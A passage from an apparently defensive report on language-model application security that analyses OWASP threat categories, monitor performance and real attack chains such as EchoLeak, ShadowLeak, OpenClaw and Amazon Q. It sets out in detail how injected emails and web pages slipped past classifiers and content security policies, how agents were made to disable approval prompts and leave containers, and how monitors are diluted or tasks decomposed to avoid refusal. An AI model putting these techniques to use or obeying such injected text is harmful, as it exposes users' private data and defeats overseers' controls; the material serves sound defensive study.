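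### Leaked instructions or leaked data

In the 2025 edition, a password in the system prompt fell under both system prompt leakage and sensitive information disclosure. Extracting only the developer's wording counted as system prompt leakage by definition, though the leak was often trivial.

OWASP widened the first category to "hidden context exposure" because an application hides more than its system prompt. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* counts the descriptions of the tools a model can call as hidden context. Invicti explains that OWASP now treats such exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective. For example, an attacker who knows which tools an agent has can write a better injection. The severity therefore ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the attacker can do next.

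Suppose the example assistant's instructions contain the line "treat mail from the accountant as trusted". The line isn't confidential in the way a contract is, and a scanner for private details would let it through. But a stranger who learns of it knows whose address to forge. The old category covered this line only because it was in the system prompt. The new category would also cover it if the application had fetched it from a settings file.

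The wider category still overlaps with sensitive information disclosure, perhaps more than before, because OWASP has broadened that category too. It now includes private data that leaks through retrieved passages, logs and the arguments of tool calls. A leaked passage from a company's internal policy could go under either heading. OWASP's advice is similar for both. It tells developers to assume that users can discover anything in the hidden context and to keep secrets out of it.

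The classification of the price list with the false bank account has also changed. Its owner might once have said that poisoning meant tampering with training data. According to Respan, the 2026 edition says poisoning can happen wherever an application takes in, retrieves or reuses data, so the saved price list now fits. The assistant's answer based on it also still counts as misinformation.

### How the lists catch up

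A threat can also be missing from a list because nobody had seen it when the list was written. For example, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE examined security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS, drew the sequence of steps, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. As the title indicates, they also found new techniques.

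The search for chokepoints is probably the more useful part for a defender. If several attacks must pass through the same step, a control there works against all of them, even if they belong to different classes. But the investigators could only look for these steps after the incidents.

Some delay is unavoidable in a catalogue based on evidence, because MITRE can add a threat only once there is evidence of it. Monthly releases keep the delay short, but it matters to an organisation that copies the catalogue into a plan once a year.

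OWASP mostly deals with new threats by stretching its existing categories. Respan gives four examples from the 2026 edition:

| New threat | Category that absorbed it |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in images or audio | Prompt injection |
| A model file that is not what its publisher says it is | Supply chain |
| Fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour | Data and model poisoning |
| Insecure code written by coding assistants | Improper output handling |

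OWASP expanded existing categories because narrow new ones would have fragmented the list for no gain. That is sensible for a list of ten, and it leaves fewer threats formally unlisted, but it creates a problem for anyone who works from the category names. A team that listed a text filter as its control for prompt injection in 2025 still has a control listed in 2026, although the category now includes instructions in photographs, which the filter never examines.

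OWASP's 2023 list had a category for tools, called Insecure Plugin Design. OWASP dropped it in 2025 and divided its contents between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from. Since then many developers have adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Under MCP a tool comes with a description that the model reads, and Wiz lists these descriptions among the places where an attacker can hide an indirect prompt injection. A single malicious tool can therefore fall under excessive agency, supply chain and prompt injection. None of these categories is specific to tools, so defenders have to combine the relevant parts of all three.

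### What OWASP's incident data can show

Sorting real incidents into a list of threats is one way to test whether the list matches reality. For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP's project leaders collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. According to ReversingLabs, 6,639 of the records held enough detail to sort.

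The remaining 1,075 records, about 14 per cent, were too vague to sort, so they do not show what share of incidents OWASP's list fails to cover. If all that was recorded is that a chatbot exposed customer details, the incident could belong to half the categories. The other 86 per cent does not measure how much the list covers either, because a classifier that must choose a category will do so even for an incident that fits none of them well.

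Prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident count alone, so at least ten other categories had more recorded incidents. Because the published list has only nine other entries, at least one of those categories must have been left out or merged into another entry.

The vote and the incident record disagreed most about two categories:

| Category | Place in the vote | Place in the incident record | Final place, 2026 |
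|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Near the top | Close to the vote | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | Close to the vote | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

In an announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. Misinformation is the category that most often involves no attacker. Perhaps the voters, mostly security people, underrated it because they are used to thinking about adversaries.

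OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. In an invented example, prompt injection scores 95 out of 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while misinformation scores 20 and 90. OWASP's weights give prompt injection a combined score of 72.5 and misinformation 37.5. With equal weights, the scores would be 50 and 55, and misinformation would rank higher.

The weighting can decide the order of the list. The project leaders defend it by arguing that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted incidents to move an entry by at most one tier, and only when the gap was wide. That seems a reasonable choice for a first attempt, but it means the final ranking still mostly reflects what practitioners worry about.

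### Does successful defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the guide's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and concludes that the low count means the defences are working.

The explanation is plausible, because vulnerability databases record flaws and successful attacks, and nobody files a report when a filter blocks an email. But the incident data can't confirm it, and several things suggest it is incomplete.

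Companies spend heavily on preventing leaks, and did so long before language models. If defensive effort lowered counts so strongly, the record should also understate the risk of sensitive information disclosure, yet for this category it matches the vote. OWASP would need to explain why defence lowers the count for one category but not the other.

The defence effect is also in tension with OWASP's own advice to assume that the model will be fooled. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Excessive agency ranks high in the record, which makes it hard to reconcile the two by supposing that injections often succeed but good containment stops them from doing damage. If that were so, excessive agency should be rare too, because applications with excessive agency lack that containment.

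A more mundane explanation is that the incidents are recorded under other categories. If an injected email makes an assistant leak a contract, the record may describe only the leak. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever their cause, so it can include those caused by injections. If the classifiers gave each incident only one label, incidents would tend to end up in categories defined by harm rather than in one defined by method. The disputes over category boundaries would then directly affect the statistics.

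Some incidents also go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Anthropic found its first three escapes by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Few organisations could search on that scale. An injection that quietly copies a file may leave even less evidence, so a low count of such incidents would not show how good the defences are.

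The choice of sources could matter for misinformation too. A database of AI harms will contain many cases of false output because victims can see them and journalists can write about them. Counting these cases gives useful evidence that the harm occurs, but weak evidence of how common it is relative to thefts that victims never discover.

OWASP could test its explanation with fairly little work by labelling a few hundred of the 6,639 sorted records twice, once for the method and once for the harm. If prompt injection rises sharply when methods are counted separately, much of the shortfall comes from the sorting. If it stays low, the defence effect becomes more likely, and OWASP could then compare teams that have strong defences with teams that don't.

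## Why combined attacks pass controls built for single categories

An incident that needs one label for its method and another for its harm has at least two steps. Controls built for single categories mostly check one step at a time, so such an attack can get through even when each control works as designed.

### Blocking events and blocking sequences

An event is anything that happens in an application, such as an email arriving, the assistant running a search, or the screen loading an image. Let A₁ be the set of events that control 1 blocks, A₂ the set that control 2 blocks, and so on up to Aₖ. Together, the controls block the union A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ, which contains every event in at least one of the sets.

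An attack is a sequence of events, and the controls stop it if any control is built to block at least one of those events. But harm can be a property of the whole sequence. If a harmful sequence contains no event that any control is built to block, the attack succeeds although no control has failed.

Adding another control of the same kind blocks more events, but it helps against a harmful sequence only if it blocks one of the events in that sequence. To stop every harmful sequence this way, a defender has to block at least one event from each, and those events also occur in harmless sequences. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to derive the minimum number of requests that a company offering a language model must refuse so that every harmful combination loses at least one part.

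The logo email is a sequence of four events:

| Event | Control that examines it | What that control lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email arrives | The filter, which finds no command to disregard anything | Which files the assistant can open, and where image requests go |
| The assistant looks up the contract number | None | – |
| The assistant writes an answer containing the image address | The scanner, which finds only details the owner may see | Who chose the address, and that displaying the image will send the number there |
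| The application requests the image | None | – |

The plan's other four controls don't help. The fingerprint check and the vulnerability scan ran before the email arrived. A single request doesn't exceed the request limit, and safety training gives the model no reason to refuse a logo.

The sequence is harmful because of how its events are related. A stranger chose the address in the last event, and the number attached to it came from a file the stranger can't open. No control in the plan has both pieces of information.

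Blocking images from unknown addresses would still stop this attack, but some newsletters would lose their pictures. The assistant also displays links, so an attacker could put the number in a link and wait for the owner to click. Blocking unknown links as well would inconvenience the owner more. Controls on single events can therefore work against combined attacks, but each one also blocks some ordinary use.

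### Splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts

In a decomposition attack, someone divides a harmful task into requests that look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, formally define it as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although no single request does. A dishonest owner of the example assistant might make three requests that each have honest uses, asking for a supplier's letterhead, then a polite note about a change of bank details, then a list of the supplier's customers.

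*LLM Censorship* (2023) describes the same problem for filters on a model's output, because a user can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. It concludes that better filters alone will not solve the problem, and that developers should treat it as a computer security problem.

An attacker can also send the parts of a task to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using 300 tasks that asked for a working program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, wrote the program without the flaw, and the weaker Llama 2 70B then added it. The pair succeeded on 43 per cent of the tasks. Alone, Llama succeeded on about 3 per cent and Opus on none, even when the researchers let each model do the task in two stages. So the gain came from combining the models and not just from splitting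 the task.

Some other pairs gained little or nothing, and the exact figures are uncertain because another language model graded the results. But the experiment shows the limits of even perfect refusal, since Opus never had to produce anything harmful that its safety training could catch.

Newer agents have the same weakness. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, first whole and then in parts. Six of the agents refused 88 to 96 per cent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent of the divided ones. These six fully completed at most 2.8 per cent of the tasks when given them whole, and between 43 and 68 per cent when given them in parts. The researchers cleared each agent's conversation history between parts, to imitate an attacker with several accounts, so the results don't show how well an agent would do if it remembered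 the earlier requests.

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the parts of each task, one at a time, to three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled about 97 per cent of the parts harmless. A task had six parts on average, so if the flags fell at random, a guard that stopped a task at its first flagged part would stop about 17 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.97⁶).

### Changing what another control relies on

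An attacker can also use one step to make a later control ineffective. Suppose the developer of the example assistant exempts the owner's contacts from the injection filter to reduce false alarms. A stranger sends a polite introduction with a business card, and the assistant adds the sender to the contacts. The filter then skips the stranger's next email, which contains instructions for the assistant.

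Adding a contact and trusting one are both ordinary actions. The filter would have checked the second email if it had arrived before its sender became a contact.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found a similar weakness in a monitor that examined only each user's most recent queries. It worked well when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful. But an attacker could defeat it by adding many harmless queries, none of which warranted blocking on its own. These pushed the earlier, suspicious queries out of the range the monitor examined.

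### Joining two permitted flows

The logo email combines two permitted flows of information. The assistant is allowed to show the owner a contract number from the private files, and the application is allowed to send a web address to an outside server to fetch an image. When the address contains the number, fetching the image also sends the number to a stranger, which nobody permitted.

In the 1980s, computer scientists studied a more abstract version of this problem in systems that hold secrets and serve users with different levels of clearance. One requirement, called non-interference, was that what users do with secret information must not affect anything that uncleared users can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) shows that two components can each meet a security requirement while the system formed by connecting them fails it.

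Components that reveal nothing separately can leak information when connected. In a small example, two components send and receive secret messages, and each publishes only whether the total number it has sent and received so far is odd or even. Each also decides at random whether to send an odd or an even number of messages, so its published answer reveals nothing about the messages it received. If the two are connected so that each receives what the other sends, both totals cover the same messages, and the published answers match unless an extra message has reached one component from outside. An observer who sees one "odd" and one "even" therefore knows that a secret message has arrived.

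Later work found conditions under which combining secure parts produces a secure system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference is preserved when parts are connected without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a property called restrictiveness, which a system has whenever all its parts have it.

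These theorems don't carry over directly to language models, but their lesson about feedback is relevant because an agent's tool results go back into its next prompt. Neither the filter nor the scanner in the example plan has any property proven to hold under this feedback.

### How many combinations there are

The ten categories in OWASP's list form 45 pairs, or 90 if order matters, and 120 groups of three. Order often matters. An attacker might use prompt injection to extract the hidden context, or first learn the hidden context and use it to write a better injection. A plan with one row per category has no place to record either combination.

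These figures mainly show that building a separate control for every combination would be impractical. It would be much easier if protection against each kind of attack also worked against mixtures. The figures don't measure danger, because many pairs make little sense as attacks and a single pair can include dozens of different ones.

Researchers have tested this with image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can fool a classifier by altering a picture slightly, and developers respond with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained classifiers against two kinds of change at once. They then compared an attacker who chose the more damaging change for each picture with one who mixed the two.

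| Pictures | Kinds of change | Accuracy when the attacker picks one | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pixel noise, and rotation or shifting | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Small photographs | Pixel noise, and rotation or shifting | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Small photographs | Two types of pixel noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The attacker who mixed the two kinds of change had to split one allowance between them, so the lower accuracy did not come from a larger total allowance. Mixing two types of noise made little difference, as Tramèr and Boneh had predicted from a simplified mathematical model. Combined attacks are therefore not always more damaging than their parts, and they seem most dangerous when the parts work in different ways.

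A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), also trained classifiers against several kinds of change and compared the results with those of Tramèr and Boneh. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) studied changes applied one after another. Searching for the most damaging order, instead of using a random one, raised the attack's success rate by an average of 7 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

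A classifier trained only against pixel noise was right on 38.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures after a change of hue, and on 2.8 per cent after six changes in sequence. Hsiung and colleagues trained another classifier on sequences of changes, and its accuracy fell from 51.0 per cent after one change to 38.9 per cent after five and 11.8 per cent after six. Training on combinations helped, but not enough to prevent the fall. Each change had its own full allowance, so part of the fall reflects a stronger attacker.

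### When several layers miss the same attack

Security teams often use several controls in layers, expecting one to catch what another misses. Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all miss the same attacks, 10 per cent still get through. Each layer's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a team has to test the layers together to find out which applies.

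The classifier for handwritten digits often failed on the same pictures under different attacks. Pixel noise fooled it on 10.4 per cent of the pictures and rotation or shifting on 14.4 per cent. At least one of the two fooled it on 16.2 per cent. Both therefore worked on 8.6 per cent (10.4 + 14.4 − 16.2), whereas independent failures would have overlapped on about 1.5 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify reliably, whatever the attack.

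That experiment is only loosely comparable to layered security, because it tested two attacks against one classifier rather than several controls against one attack. Even so, three filters built on similar language models may well miss the same unusual phrasing.

Combined attacks also complicate this calculation, because a team usually measures a layer's 10 per cent miss rate on the kind of attack the layer was built to catch. None of the example plan's controls was built to recognise the logo email, so their miss rates for it are close to 100 per cent. The product of the three rates is also close to 100 per cent, even if the layers are fully independent.

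### Monitoring the whole sequence

The obvious reply is to add a monitor that examines the whole sequence. The union argument doesn't apply to this monitor because it can block sequences as well as single events. In the example assistant, it could stop any request that would send text from a private file to an address supplied by a stranger.

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries and judged them together. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judging users instead of single queries raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one they had trained for the task. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by diluting their harmful queries with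 harmless ones.

Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work, some containing divided tasks and others prompt injections. The results below are for monitors that use Gemma 4. The last two columns allow false alarms on up to 10 per cent of harmless transcripts. "In time" means after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it carries out the final goal.

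| What the monitor judges | AUC, divided tasks | AUC, injections | Divided tasks flagged | Divided tasks flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the agent's messages separately | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 43% |

The monitor that judged messages separately did surprisingly well on divided tasks, perhaps partly because agents in these transcripts often took a plainly harmful step, such as sending a phishing email. A task made entirely of harmless steps, like the logo email, would probably be harder for it to detect.

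The monitor that judged the conversation's intent did little better than guessing on injections. Every injection transcript contained a malicious instruction, so the monitor couldn't tell from the text whether the agent had followed it or ignored it. A control can therefore examine the whole sequence and still work for only one category. Judging the agent's action worked for both categories.

### What this monitoring costs

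A monitor that checks each message once reads an amount of text proportional to the length of the conversation. If it rereads the whole conversation after each message, that amount grows with the square of the length. For 72 messages of equal length, it reads 2,628 messages' worth of text instead of 72, about 36 times as much. Checking only after the agent's own messages reduces the amount of reading, as does keeping a short list of suspicious queries.

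False alarms may be a bigger burden than computing. A 10 per cent false-alarm rate would interrupt 100 of every 1,000 harmless sessions. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit on false alarms to 2 per cent, five of six combinations of monitor and threat had no usable setting with Gemma 4. With most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28 to 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

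Timing matters because nobody can recall data that has already left. Even the best monitor in the study, which first extracted relevant quotations and then judged them, flagged only about half the divided tasks in time. Most of the other flags came too early, before the agent had committed to anything harmful, and acting on them would interrupt much legitimate work. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because someone has to keep and examine a record of what they do.

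A company that offers a model to the public must also decide which requests belong together. Sun and colleagues show that when the defender knows who will combine the answers, a monitor can stop the attack by blocking the last missing part, without refusing any honest user. Without that knowledge, an attacker's requests can look just like honest requests for the same help. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the defender can reduce the attacker's success rate to no lower than 1 − B/D, where B is the expected number of honest requests the defender blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

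One test used 91 tasks made up of 365 parts, with each part matched to one honest request. Stopping every task meant blocking 91 honest requests, or about 25 per cent. Halving the attacker's success would mean blocking half as many. The defender's position is worse if the attacker can retry.

The developer of the example assistant can record all four events of the logo email together, without guessing who is behind them, because they happen in one application on behalf of one owner. The pair of models tested by Jones and colleagues is harder to monitor, because an attacker can run the weaker model privately, and the company behind the stronger one would see only the harmless part of the work.

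## Attack chains recorded in real assistants and agents

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an attack very similar to the invented logo email worked on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. One email could make it send an organisation's private data to a stranger. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, nobody had exploited it.

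### How EchoLeak worked

In the researchers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), only employees can put questions to Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot reads the mailbox.

The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to block prompt injections. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the message through.

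Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Retrieval systems generally look for passages close in meaning to the question, so a short email on one subject would rarely come up. The researchers therefore sent a long email with sections on many ordinary office subjects.

The email contained instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive information it had access to, once the email was in the model's input, and put that information in a web address. The employee was allowed to see all of it, so the search itself broke no rule.

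The researchers needed several tries to get the data out. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them, so the attack worked if the employee clicked the link. The researchers then switched to an image, which a browser loads without a click. The browser blocked it because their server was not covered by Microsoft's content security policy, a list of domains from which the page may load material. They searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation, and another in Teams, which required no action from the employee. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, which passed the data to the researchers.

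Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, match each step to a category in OWASP's 2023 list:

| Step | OWASP category, 2023 edition | Control responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Prompt injection | Injection classifier | It missed instructions worded for a person |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question about internal matters | Excessive agency | Least privilege | Copilot was designed to search both together |
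| The answer contains an outside link | Insecure output handling | Link filter | It did not recognise one way of writing links |
| The answer contains an outside image | Sensitive information disclosure | Content security policy | It blocked the direct request |
| Teams fetches the address | Both of the previous two | Content security policy | Teams was on the permitted list |
| The answer leaves out its source | Overreliance | References to sources | Copilot obeyed an instruction not to mention the email |

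The six steps fall into five categories, though others have sorted them differently. Ravia lists three OWASP numbers without giving the edition. They fit the attack in the 2025 edition, where they stand for prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, and data and model poisoning, but in the 2023 edition the last number stands for denial of service. Microsoft's record, as reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, lists the weakness type as injection, although the advisory's title describes the flaw as information disclosure, so a count of vulnerabilities by type would include the injection but miss the leak.

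### A gap or three weak controls?

EchoLeak is only partly an example of good controls failing in combination. The classifier and the link filter each failed to block what they were designed to block, and a perfect version of either would have stopped the attack as described. Reddy and Gujral also conclude that Microsoft's defences failed under modest pressure.

In the last step, by contrast, both components worked as intended. The content security policy allowed a Microsoft domain, and the Teams service fetched an address. The policy was safe only if a request to a permitted domain went no further, but the Teams service passed the request on. Retrieval was also a gap, because no control separated a stranger's email from the company's files.

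Ravia proposes a new class for this, the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to the stack overflow, a kind of buffer overflow. Giving stack overflows their own name mattered for the development of stack canaries, which make them very hard to exploit. This is a good argument for finer classes. But a scope violation, like the harm in the logo email, depends on both where an instruction came from and what data it reaches, so a filter that reads one email can't detect it. Aim sold protection of this kind, so it had a commercial reason to want the category.

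### The fix, and similar flaws

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published the advisory on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral mention two reported changes to Copilot: it now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside material, and organisations can stop it from using outside messages in some contexts. The second change protects more broadly because it separates strangers' text from private files, whatever route the data might take out. It also makes Copilot less useful, since some of those messages contain answers users need.

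Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak appeared six months later and required no click. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short comment on Ravia's account, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

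In an exercise called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden text made ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and open a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's own computer or network could miss it. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025. MITRE records a later exercise, ZombieAgent, that got around a control preventing ChatGPT from building or changing web addresses. The researchers supplied a set of complete addresses, and ChatGPT leaked the data through its choice of which ones to open. In these cases the vendor blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent could still combine access to private data, text from strangers and outside requests.

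Microsoft announced two more Copilot disclosure flaws in 2026, both already fixed, in *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. It attributes both to a failure to neutralise special elements, a description too general to show whether the same combination caused them.

### Postmark, OpenClaw and Amazon Q

The Postmark case was a real attack, and the attacker got the data. Postmark sends email on behalf of companies. In 2025 someone published a tool that lets agents send mail through the service, and called it postmark-mcp, a name Postmark had not registered. The first versions did not copy messages to the publisher. After the tool passed 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that blind-copied every message to the publisher's own address.

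In OWASP's categories, the false name and the bad update are supply-chain problems, and the copied mail is sensitive information disclosure. The relevant control was the review of new tools, which found nothing because the bad update came later. By then the tool was already approved, and it was sending messages that users had asked for. Checking every update might have caught the change, so the failure was mainly that a supply-chain control was applied at the wrong time.

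In a February 2026 exercise by the security company HiddenLayer, a user asked the OpenClaw agent to summarise a web page. Text on the page imitated the markers that separate the user's messages from other material in OpenClaw's input, so the model treated part of the page as a request from its user. This was a prompt injection combined with a jailbreak. The agent then downloaded and ran a script, which it could do because it had access to a command line, a form of excessive agency. The script added instructions to a settings file that OpenClaw copies into its system prompt. This step is closest to data and model poisoning in OWASP's broad 2026 sense. From then on, when the user greeted the agent, it fetched new tasks from the researchers' server and carried them out.

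In its study of OpenClaw, MITRE labels the instructions on the web page as indirect prompt injection and those in the settings file as direct. The attacker's text had moved from a source the agent should distrust to the one it trusts most, where a filter on web pages would not check it.

In another OpenClaw exercise, from the security company DepthFirst, a single click on a link let a script steal an access token. The script used the token to turn off the agent's requests for user approval and to move the agent out of its isolated container. Both controls might otherwise have worked well against the next command.

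In July 2025, an outsider obtained an access token with wider permissions than it needed and used it to add code to the public repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Four days later the change went out automatically in a new release, which makes the incident a supply-chain compromise. The code did no harm, but it started the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources (prompt injection) and with its approval requests turned off (excessive agency).

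Three controls could have stopped this attack, but the token's permissions were too broad, the release process did not catch the change, and the attacker's code switched off user approval. A syntax error in that code prevented the damage. Amazon withdrew the release by 25 July, eight days after publishing it. MITRE's summary mentions the error, but its list of steps describes the deletion as if it had happened, so a researcher who counted techniques from that list would include data destruction that never took place.

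### Testing chains under controlled conditions

Case reports can't show how often an agent would go along with such a sequence. Li, He and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *STAC* with 483 artificial cases. In their example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a copy exists, then to clear out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

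One language model planned each chain of two to six tool calls. Every call but the last had to be harmless. Another program ran the calls in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office, and repaired any that failed. A third wrote ordinary-sounding requests that would lead the agent under test to make the early calls. A fourth then tried up to three times to persuade the agent to make the final call.

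The eight agents ran on models including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-32B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. On average, 91.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The lowest rate was 77.8 per cent, for a small model that often was not capable enough to finish the task.

The tested agents never performed the early steps. Li and colleagues gave them a conversation history in which those steps had already happened, so the result is less clear than it looks. In a comparison on 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time with this history and 72.8 per cent of the time with a single request for the final action. The history helped, but most attacks would have worked without any chain. The attacker was also the agent's own user and knew the whole environment, unlike the sender of the EchoLeak email.

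Li and colleagues ran a harder test with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover what the environment contained. The attack success rate fell to 35.5 per cent with prepared chains and 12.5 per cent without them. The test had only 32 tasks, so the difference amounts to about seven tasks.

All the defences they tried were additions to the agent's instructions. The table gives the attack success rates against GPT-4.1.

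| Defence | After one attempt | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each tool call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Add lessons from earlier attacks in the same environments | 68.5% | 78.1% |

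Weighing harms helped a great deal at first, but most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker tried again. Attackers who knew the exact wording of a defence did 7 to 10 points worse. They argued with the defence openly, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. The study did not test separate monitors or limits on permissions, so it provides little evidence about whether controls outside the model would hold.

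MT-AgentRisk, a 2026 benchmark, also divides harmful tasks into several turns, but its individual steps may be openly harmful. Li and colleagues' judge model rated 27.4 per cent of its prompts as harmful and none of STAC's. The attacks succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because it covered only 124 MT-AgentRisk sequences and the judge was the same model that planned STAC's chains. The 2026 experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues is better evidence in one respect, because its agents had to carry out every part themselves. Most still completed a large share of the divided tasks.

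### Sorting attacks by stage

If attacks come in sequences, a defender could sort them by stage instead of by class. Security teams have done this for ordinary break-ins since 2011, when the defence company Lockheed Martin published its "kill chain", a list of the stages an intruder goes through. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware. The table applies the paper's seven stages to two of the cases above. The EchoLeak column follows the paper's analysis, and the OpenClaw column is this report's application of its definitions.

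| Stage | Meaning | EchoLeak | OpenClaw exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's input | Email | Web page |
| Privilege escalation | The model does what it would normally refuse | Automatic mixing of retrieved text | Imitated markers |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt finds out what the application can reach | – | – |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | Email stays in the searchable mailbox | Settings file |
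| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | – | Task list on a server |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or programs | – | – |
| Actions on objective | The harm itself | Data leaves | Attacker directs the agent |

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 prominent studies and incidents this way. None of the three from 2023 had four or more stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. (That makes 22 cases with four or more stages, though their abstract says 21.) No case had more than five. They conclude that attacks are growing longer. They may be right, but they chose prominent cases, and researchers who want attention have a reason to build more elaborate demonstrations each year.

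Planning defences by attack stage makes some gaps easier to see. A plan with a single row for "prompt injection" can look complete even if nobody has thought about persistence, which would be an obvious blank in a plan with one row per stage. When Brodt and colleagues listed existing defences by stage, they found three for command and control, three for lateral movement and none for reconnaissance. Most of the work had gone into the first two stages. A defender who assumes the first stage will succeed can use this list to decide what to do next.

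But attackers can skip stages, as Brodt and colleagues point out, and a control on a skipped stage does nothing. They also say that initial access may be enough when the injected text asks for something the model would do anyway. The logo email, for example, needs no jailbreak, reconnaissance or remote control, so most of the controls in a seven-stage plan would not affect it.

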